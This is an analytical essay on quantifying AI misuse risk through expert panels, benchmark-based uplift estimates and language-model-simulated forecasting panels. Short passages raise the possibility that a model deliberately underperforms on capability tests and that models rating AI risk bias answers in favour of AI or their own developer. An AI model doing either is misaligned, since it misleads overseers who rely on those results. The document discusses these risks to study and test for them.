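The tasks came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each exercise, which gives a rough order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues chose five exercises related to malware, whose fastest times ranged from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours.

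Of the twenty specialists in cybersecurity and AI who were invited, seven answered every question. The experts worked in two groups during a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes for each task: seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. All started from the same baseline, a 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

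After the workshop, the researchers found that two of the seven had misunderstood the question and excluded their answers. These are the averages of the other five experts' final estimates:

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | First group (3 experts) | Second group (2 experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| Exploit a memory error | 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
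| Get around an input filter | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Escape from a restricted Python program | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Get past a web firewall | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that saturates Cybench by solving practically all its tasks, they estimate a 40% to 65% chance. For the hardest task, three of the five experts gave final answers of 70% or 75% and two gave 38%, all outside that range.

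The upper end of the curve also depends on the firewall task. Four Cybench tasks took humans longer, one of them more than 24 hours, but the researchers left them out because they were less relevant to malware.

### Why the two groups disagreed

The first group reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would supply what they lack. The first group also thought the harder exercises came close to the complications of real malware development. The second group saw the exercises as isolated puzzles and thought real malware has to deal with many connected problems at once. They also thought few criminals know how to build a language model into an effective system, so even a model with a perfect score would give criminals little help.

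The disagreement is about what the benchmark measures, so a more accurate score would not settle it. Murray and colleagues call the distance between test results and their real-world consequences the *inference gap*. They suggest that the largest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter, and write that "building more CTFs won't help" (CTFs are capture-the-flag exercises).

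The two groups' estimates show poor reliability. On the hardest task, the first group's average implies an uplift of 47 percentage points and the second group's an uplift of 13. The members of each group agreed closely, so a developer who had run only one group would have had no sign of the other answer. On the fourth task, discussion narrowed the first group's answers from 40–60% to 55–60%, and both members of the second group ended at 33%, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 points.

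Discussion probably didn't create the whole gap, though. On the first task, the three experts in the first group gave the three highest of the five answers before anyone had talked about it. With random assignment, this would happen one time in ten. The organisers had assigned people by employer, to split up colleagues and mix the public and private sectors, so the groups may have contained different kinds of people.

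The wording may also explain some of the gap. Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how skilled the criminals were at using language models and how much time they had. It was also unclear whether "can solve" meant once or consistently.

Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Even so, one lowered an answer from 45% to 40% on the third task, which seemed more tedious than creative. An organiser could measure this effect by giving different experts the tasks in different orders.

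### Where models stand on Cybench

The curve quickly became outdated. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, and the leading model solved 55% to 60% in October 2025. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports about 100%, counting a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts.

Counting a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds is generous, because a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 96% chance of solving the task at least once. This may still be the right measure for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed, but it doesn't show that the model solves the task consistently.

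Either way, the relevant part of the curve is now its upper end, where the two groups disagreed most. A model that only just solves every task also gets the same benchmark score as one that is far more capable. A panel that wants its curve to stay useful as models improve has to include tasks well beyond current models, even though experts find these the hardest to judge.

### SaferAI's six steps

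Murray and colleagues later built the hardest-task question into a method for estimating the annual harm from a whole type of attack. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities for cyberattacks alone, so analysts keep the plausible and historically common ones, and those in which AI is likely to matter.
2. Break each scenario into parameters. For an attack, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the loss from a successful attack.
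3. Estimate the baseline, which is the value of each parameter without AI, from incident reports and past frequencies. A specialist then reviews the figures.
4. Choose an indicator for each parameter, usually a benchmark. Its tasks should resemble the attack step, and the best models should score well below the maximum, a condition that Cybench no longer meets.
5. Ask a panel for the uplift. Experts answer the hardest-task question for about five tasks per parameter, using the four-part format of the IDEA protocol. "Can solve" now means more than nine times out of ten, which removes one of the workshop's ambiguities.
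6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation to get a distribution of annual harm.

The parts of a scenario are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark than the whole, but a list of parts may leave out a route to harm that an expert answering one broad question would have included. Estimating each part also takes longer, and one scenario can require up to a month of part-time work from each expert.

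In the last step, the program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Pooling the answers this late keeps each expert's estimates together, so an expert's pessimism about one parameter is combined with the same expert's pessimism about others. The result is an equally weighted linear pool of the experts' complete models.

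### Three false estimates

The uplift estimates all start from the baseline, so an error in the baseline affects all of them. Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice such an error. They changed three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert with a warning that it might contain false values.

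| Attack step | Original | False value | The expert's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | A little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle |

His comments pointed in the right direction on all three false values. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since someone guessing the direction would do the same one time in eight. The researchers published only these comments, so we can't tell how often he also objected to genuine values. He had been told to look for errors, which ordinary reviewers aren't, and he called a 20-point increase only "a little high". The check also compares his opinion with the team's, and both could be wrong about real attacks.

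### What a panel of nine disagreed about

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the six steps to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They convened human experts for only one, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, and used language models as the panel for the other eight.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. Each estimated ten parameters at five levels of difficulty, giving a best guess, a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. They repeated the exercise after an online discussion led by superforecasters. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

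The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, numbers of attempts and losses than about probabilities. Disagreement about these quantities also grew as the tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The researchers point out that the scale may partly explain this. A probability with a baseline of 25% can at most quadruple, but an expert can predict fifty times as many attacks.

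Disagreement about the number of attackers can change the total risk more than disagreement about a probability. Two experts who say 40% and 60% for one attack step differ by a factor of 1.5, while two who say 50 and 500 for the number of attackers differ by a factor of ten. The 2025 workshop on malware asked only about a probability, so its panel probably had the easier part of the problem.

Small disagreements about probabilities can also compound. Two experts who differ by a factor of 1.3 on each of ten steps differ by a factor of about 14 on the whole attack. In an analysis of all nine scenarios, no single factor explained most of the uncertainty about the total.

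Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same value for all five tasks. Both may have had reasons, but a simple automatic check could flag such answers while the experts are still available to explain them.

The researchers also compared the width of each expert's ranges with how far the expert's best guesses were from the group's average. We might expect experts who know that their colleagues disagree to give wider ranges. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly did this. They may still be right, since an outlier may know something the others don't. Without outcomes, nobody can calculate this panel's interval coverage.

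The human panel's distribution of annual losses was so lopsided that its mean lay above the middle half of the simulated values. A few very high estimates therefore determined the expected loss. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

### Fat tails and dependence

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates total risk when losses have a fat tail, meaning a few rare events account for much of the harm. Experts give a most likely value and a range for the *average* loss, and few people can intuit how much a rare disaster adds to an average.

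For quantities such as losses, the method fits a distribution with a fixed minimum and maximum, whose mean is

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6.

With values of $100,000, $500,000 and $5 million, the mean is about $1.2 million. If one attack in 1,000 actually costs $1 billion, such attacks add $1 million to the average, but the simulation never produces a loss that large. The researchers recommend modelling these rare, extreme losses separately.

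The method also leaves out some of the dependence between parameters. The number of attackers should rise as attacks become more likely to succeed, but the model doesn't link the two. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is useful to attackers. If it is, they make 300 attempts and 30% succeed. Otherwise, they make 100 attempts and 10% succeed. The expected number of successes is (90 + 10)/2 = 50, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives only 200 × 20% = 40.

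Drawing one expert at a time doesn't solve this problem, because each expert's own parameters can still be correlated in ways the model leaves out.

The benchmark results are another shared source of error. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on its score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would affect the total more than any other parameter.

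### Risk conditional on a test result

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar kind of question about biological weapons in its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They then estimated it again, assuming that an AI model had achieved certain results, such as matching a team of leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

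The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year at the time of the survey and at 1.5% a year if a model matched the virologists. Over ten years, these rates imply chances of about 3% and 14%. With screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on models, the estimate fell to 0.4% a year.

Unlike the malware workshop, this study had experts estimate the probability of a disaster directly from a test result. This avoids multiplying many uncertain steps but hides the reasons for the fivefold increase. Two experts could both say 1.5%, one because they expected more people to attempt an attack and the other because they expected more attempts to succeed.

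Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested existing models, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied that the risk had risen to 1.5%.

But the surprise is also evidence about the test. An expert who expected the result in 2032 may have imagined a model that would also have many other abilities by then. If a 2025 model passes, the expert could conclude that the danger has arrived early or that the test was easier than it looked. The original answer doesn't show which conclusion the expert would draw, so an organiser should ask in advance how the estimate would change if the result came much sooner than expected.

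### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

A randomised trial can measure uplift without an expert having to infer it from benchmark scores. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet with or without language models. The participants attempted practical tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

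Of the participants with language models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with models did better on four of five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that having a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

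In this result, models that matched specialists on written questions gave beginners at most modest help in the laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the virology test. The result supports the view of the malware workshop's second group that solving isolated problems is a poor guide to completing a whole project.

The trial doesn't rule out a substantial effect, however. Only about nine people completed the main sequence, so the 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had. The trial also tested only beginners and mid-2025 models, so it can't show how much trained biologists would gain, or how beginners or biologists would do with more capable models.

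In terms of F × P × H, the trial measures part of P for one kind of attacker. Experts must still judge how many people would try and how much harm they would cause. Murray and colleagues also note that trials are expensive, apply to a particular model and quickly become outdated. Nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers, or with a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Are benchmarks too poor a proxy?

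Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks insufficient for risk modelling. A benchmark can indicate whether a model has an ability, but not how likely someone is to use it or with what consequences. Benchmark designers want tests that are simple, controlled and easy to repeat, but a risk model has to account for what happens when defenders respond and plans go wrong. Jackson and colleagues therefore warn against relying on elicitation to make up for the limits of such tests.

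In the cyberattack models, for example, Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access), so they had to base estimates for those steps on tests of hacking and finding software flaws. An expert making such an estimate is mostly guessing how these abilities correlate in language models.

They reply that writing out the steps shows where better measurement is needed. Without the malware workshop, a developer might have commissioned a harder set of exercises. The two groups' reasons suggest instead testing whether people with ordinary technical skills can complete a realistic project with help from a strong model.

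Such a study could be small. Suppose 30 teams try to develop harmless test malware against a simulated company, and each group of experts agrees that its estimate applies to these teams. The first group expects 72% to succeed and the second expects 38%. If 20 teams succeed, that result is about 125 times as likely under the first group's estimate as under the second's. Even if the teams differ from real criminals, testing 30 of them could do more to resolve the disagreement than giving the model another hundred exercises.

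This is a good argument for building the models, but it doesn't make their current totals reliable. Two groups given the same materials differed by a factor of nearly two on a single step, so a company shouldn't use the models to decide that a risk is just below its limit, though it can use them to choose its next experiment.

The estimates could also be tested against real attacks. One of the models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI saturates BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect security firms would notice it. If attacks don't increase, the estimates need revision, but the cause of an increase would be harder to establish because AI models, attackers and defences are all changing at once. Registering the predicted size and date of the increase in advance would at least prevent the researchers from counting any rise as a success.

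## Language models as panel members

The nine cyberattack models needed thousands of estimates, and a human panel supplied them for only one model. Murray and colleagues used language models for the other eight, partly because suitable experts are scarce. A language model can cheaply answer as many questions as the organiser likes, but it is harder to establish whether its answers should be used in a risk model.

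### How a simulated panel works

In Scalable Delphi, Lorenz and Fritz run the usual Delphi rounds with a language model as both the panel members and the mediator. The organiser supplies the question, the evidence and a set of *personas*, which are short descriptions of invented experts. The cybersecurity panels had five: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The model answers separately as each persona, giving an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. It then acts as mediator and writes the anonymous summary, before answering again as each persona with a revised estimate. The organiser pools the final estimates, usually by taking the mean, or the median if a few answers are very high.

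Repeating the malware workshop this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69. The ransomware study took 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1, or $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. At these prices, an organiser can change one piece of evidence and run the whole panel again. But a developer could run it twenty times with slightly different wording and publish the lowest result. An independent organiser should therefore fix the models, prompts and number of runs in advance.

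### Predicting benchmark scores

Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on numbers they could check, since nobody can look up the true chance that an attack will succeed. They used the success rates of AI agents on the hacking benchmarks Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, the last of which contains 1,507 software flaws. They hid one score at a time, showed the panel the others with a description of each agent, and averaged the five personas' estimates of the missing score. The panel estimated each score in a single round, so the test did not cover the mediation.

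| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error in points (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the other agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

These are good results, and the models don't seem to have achieved them by remembering the scores. When the researchers asked for the Cybench scores without supplying any evidence, GPT-5.1 was off by an average of 18.9 points and Opus 4.1 by 13.4. Two of three open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well as the commercial ones.

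The panels did much worse when the researchers replaced the names of the agents and benchmarks with neutral labels and left only the numbers. The correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guesses near the average naturally produce a negative correlation here, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest. On BountyBench, the correlation within each type of task fell from 0.71 to 0.30. (The 0.97 in the table is higher because it also reflects the fact that agents find it much easier to fix flaws than to discover them.)

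Showing the panels the agents' names restored most of the accuracy, while a description of the benchmark alone barely helped. The panels therefore mostly used knowledge of which AI models are stronger than which, and placed the missing score between its neighbours. This knowledge is useful, but a failure that has never occurred has no neighbours with known rates. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, and a panel that rates a new, more capable system is in the same position.

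The ranges were much less reliable than the central estimates, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals. If the errors followed a bell curve, 90% coverage would require ranges about 1.3 times as wide on the best benchmark and 3.2 times as wide on the worst. Nobody knows which correction to use for a question about a rare failure. A risk model that samples from the uncorrected ranges will probably understate its uncertainty, even if the central estimates are good.

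### Repeating three human studies

Lorenz and Fritz also gave simulated panels the questions from three human studies. In the malware workshop, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first human group's by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the second group by at least 11.6 points on average. If the workshop had recruited only people like those in the second group, GPT-5.1's answers would have looked like a clear exaggeration of the risk.

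In the second study, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues (2019) asked specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050, with strong warming, the human median was 120 millimetres, while both models gave about 65. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz then added measurements made after the original study, which lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%, but nobody can yet say whether the new estimates are better.

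On the third study, the ransomware panel, the models' probabilities were close to the human ones, but some of the other quantities were far apart. These are the final medians for an AI model that can solve the hardest benchmark task. I have multiplied the first two rows to get the third, which is only approximate for medians:

| | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
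| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two models' totals differ by a factor of 19. The panels' written reasons don't explain the gap, because both sets include the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. A reader who checked only whether the reasons were sensible would have accepted both totals.

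### The ransom question

Another question in the ransomware study was how large the average ransom would be across successful attacks. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay, and they pay $550,000 on average. The average in the question could be taken over victims who pay, which gives $550,000, or over all victims, which gives $165,000 (30% of $550,000).

The human experts used the first meaning, which was the intended one. In both the GPT-5.1 and the Opus 4.1 panels, four of the five personas started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading the models' *reasoning traces*, the working text that a model produces before its answer. They then reworded the question to make clear that it was about victims who pay. The first-round medians were:

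| Panel | Easiest task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | $550,000 | $750,000 |
| GPT-5.1, original wording | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| GPT-5.1, new wording | $575,000 | $700,000 |
| Opus 4.1, original wording | $175,000 | $575,000 |
| Opus 4.1, new wording | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |

The misreading could have caused a large error in a risk model. If the model later multiplied the ransom by the 30% chance of payment, it would count that chance twice and give an average loss of $49,500 per successful attack instead of $165,000.

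The traces were essential for Opus 4.1 because it mentioned only modest increases in its written reasons and never the calculation. A trace may not faithfully record how a model reached its answer, but here the new wording served as a test of the explanation. Under that wording, every estimate for the easiest task moved to within 6% of $550,000.

Mediation made the error worse. One Opus 4.1 persona had used the intended meaning and answered $575,000 for the easiest task. The mediator's summary gave a panel average of $254,000 and mentioned that one estimate was notably higher. The persona then cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and pointed out that the others had probably mixed in the chance of payment. Automatically discarding outliers would have removed the only correct reading from each panel.

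The researchers had a human panel to compare with, and the large gap gave them a reason to look for a mistake. They would have had no such warning if the humans had misread the question in the same way. Still, this suggests that simulated panels can be useful even if their estimates are wrong. An organiser can run one before the human panel meets, look for personas that interpret a question differently, and fix the wording.

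### Five personas are not five experts

Personas, which are meant to stand in for the different careers of human panel members, add little variety. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After mediation, personas differed by only 0.5 points and models by 4.4. Replacing the five specialist personas with five identical "superforecasters" changed the malware estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

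The formula for correlated errors gives a rough idea of what such a panel is worth. If the squared gaps reflect the two sources of variation, the errors of two personas on one model have a correlation of about

4.8² / (4.8² + 2.4²) = 0.8.

Five personas are then equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts. After mediation, the correlation is about 0.99, and the five are equivalent to 1.01 experts. Even this is an overestimate, because the calculation ignores any error that both models share.

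Near-unanimity after the second round is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the disagreement between models. Expert personas may still be worth using, since Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which personas improved the answers. But an organiser with a fixed budget should add a model from another company before adding another persona.

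This also matters when an organiser pools estimates from people and models. Suppose five human experts estimate a likelihood of 1 in 1,000, and five personas on one model give 1 in 100,000. If all ten estimates have equal weight, their geometric mean is 1 in 10,000. If the organiser first combines the personas into a single member with the same weight as each human, it is about 1 in 2,200. The second figure is easier to defend, because under the first method anyone could pull the result towards the model's estimate by writing more personas.

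### Lower estimates and narrower ranges

Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas for their own simulated panel. The prompt asked the model to break a benchmark task into steps, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, consider what its range implied and then give a final answer. They used a single round because a second one had not noticeably improved the estimates. A cybersecurity expert checked all the values for implausible ones.

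On ransomware, the simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the nine human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. However, its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the losses were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If all three were 70% lower, their product would be 0.3³, or about one thirty-seventh of the human figure. In the full risk model, the increase in total risk calculated from the human panel's estimates was in some cases more than ten times that calculated from the simulated panel's.

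The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and their ranges were narrower, especially for highly capable AI. Some of their answers were inconsistent with the prompt, which stated that a model able to solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones. The estimated risk should therefore never fall as the tasks get harder, but for some parameters it did. An organiser can check for this automatically. Murray and colleagues suggest that the estimates may reflect the tasks' difficulty more accurately than the ranking does, or may reflect how relevant each task was to the attack.

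*LLM-Simulated Expert Judgement for Quantitative AI Risk Estimation* (2025), by Otter Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI, describes a similar pattern in earlier experiments. The simulated estimates resembled those of the more conservative human experts. Jackson and colleagues regard the estimates as internally coherent and plausible in direction, but note that nobody has shown they are accurate in absolute terms. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated results may underestimate total risk. This possible underestimate affects the eight attack models that had no human panel.

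Raising every simulated estimate to correct for this would be a mistake, because the direction of the gap between model and human estimates, which may not be an error, depends on the model and the prompt. On the same ransomware scenario, Opus 4.1 estimated almost six times as many attackers as the human panel did.

The human panel may also be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of forecasters who did not yet know the results of the laboratory trial with beginners. The median forecast was that 12% of people without language models and 27% of people with them would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 7% without and 5% with. The trial was about biology, so it doesn't show whose ransomware estimates are better, but a simulated estimate isn't wrong simply because it is lower than a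 human one.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The most ambitious simulated panel so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard where language models estimate the risk of global catastrophe and update their forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources.

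At its launch in September 2026, the panel consisted of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute selects the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and takes no more than one from each model family. The published forecast is the unweighted median of the four. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of humanity. These are the forecasts from 10 September 2026, alongside the answers that LEAP's human experts gave to similar questions in May and June:

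| | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, AIRO | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI, LEAP experts | | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any cause, AIRO | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Any cause, LEAP experts | | | 4.2% | 10% |

The four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so those two must add up to 12%, and neither can be below 4.5% because the highest forecast was 7.5%. Opus 5 was therefore well below the other three, which the median does not show. The mean would have been about 5.3%, so the pooling rule matters much less here than it did on the invented database panel.

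The models also make conditional forecasts. They predicted that the highest score on the capabilities index would reach 176 by 10 March 2027. When each model instead assumed faster progress, at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the pooled probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Conditional forecasts can be checked for coherence without waiting for a catastrophe. If a model gives a catastrophe a 0.6% chance under above-median progress and a 0.4% chance under below-median progress, its overall forecast should be 0.5%. A forecast that passes this check can still be far from the truth.

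The main evidence for trusting the panel comes from ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasts on questions that later receive an answer. In July 2026, a language model matched the superforecasters on this test, which makes it hard to dismiss language models as forecasters in general. But Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench has not covered the specialised technical questions that matter most for AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on questions that were later answered had almost no relationship to their estimates of catastrophic risk.

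Updating the forecasts every week doesn't solve this problem. By the end of 2030 the dashboard will have produced more than 200 forecasts of whether an AI catastrophe will happen by then, and a single outcome will settle all of them. AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms, such as cyber incidents, will provide better tests because more of those events will happen.

### Errors that models share

Using models from several companies removes only the errors they don't share. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 come from different companies, but four of the five personas in each panel misread the ransom question in the same way, and both models gave about half the human estimate for sea level in 2050. A panel of these two models would have looked reassuringly consistent on both questions.

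Shared errors seem to be common among language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so a panel of the highest-scoring models would tend to make the same mistakes.

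AIRO's four models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Language models also learn from much of the same text, and a web search may lead all four to the same pages, possibly including LEAP's published forecasts. If the models read those forecasts, any agreement between AIRO and LEAP would be partly due to the models repeating them. The organiser could test for this by running the panel with and without access to other people's forecasts. A more varied panel might include models from more developers, models trained on different data, and people who have seen incident reports that aren't public.

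### Rating systems like themselves

Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the models that estimate the risk are built in the same way as the systems under assessment. If training gives language models a mistaken picture of how such systems behave, a panel of them will probably repeat the mistake. More capable models may also recognise that their answers could affect decisions about AI, and deliberately bias those answers. There is no evidence that this has happened on AIRO, but nobody could rule it out from a panel's answers alone. Even if the estimates were accurate, policymakers might reasonably hesitate to rely on them, which is one reason Jackson and colleagues favour combining simulated panels with human oversight.

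The organiser could test for some kinds of bias by giving every panel member the same log of a coding agent's mistakes and changing only the name of the agent's developer. Suppose a model from company A estimates the deletion rate at 1 in 5,000 when the log names company A and 1 in 1,000 when it names company B, while company B's model does the opposite. Each model would be favouring its own developer.

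This comparison would miss a bias in favour of AI systems in general. To test for that, the organiser could attribute the same log to a human contractor and ask for the same estimate. People may also have biases about contractors and AI agents, so a human panel should answer both versions too. A model that detected the experiment could give the same answer to both versions, so different answers would be stronger evidence of bias than identical answers would be of no bias.
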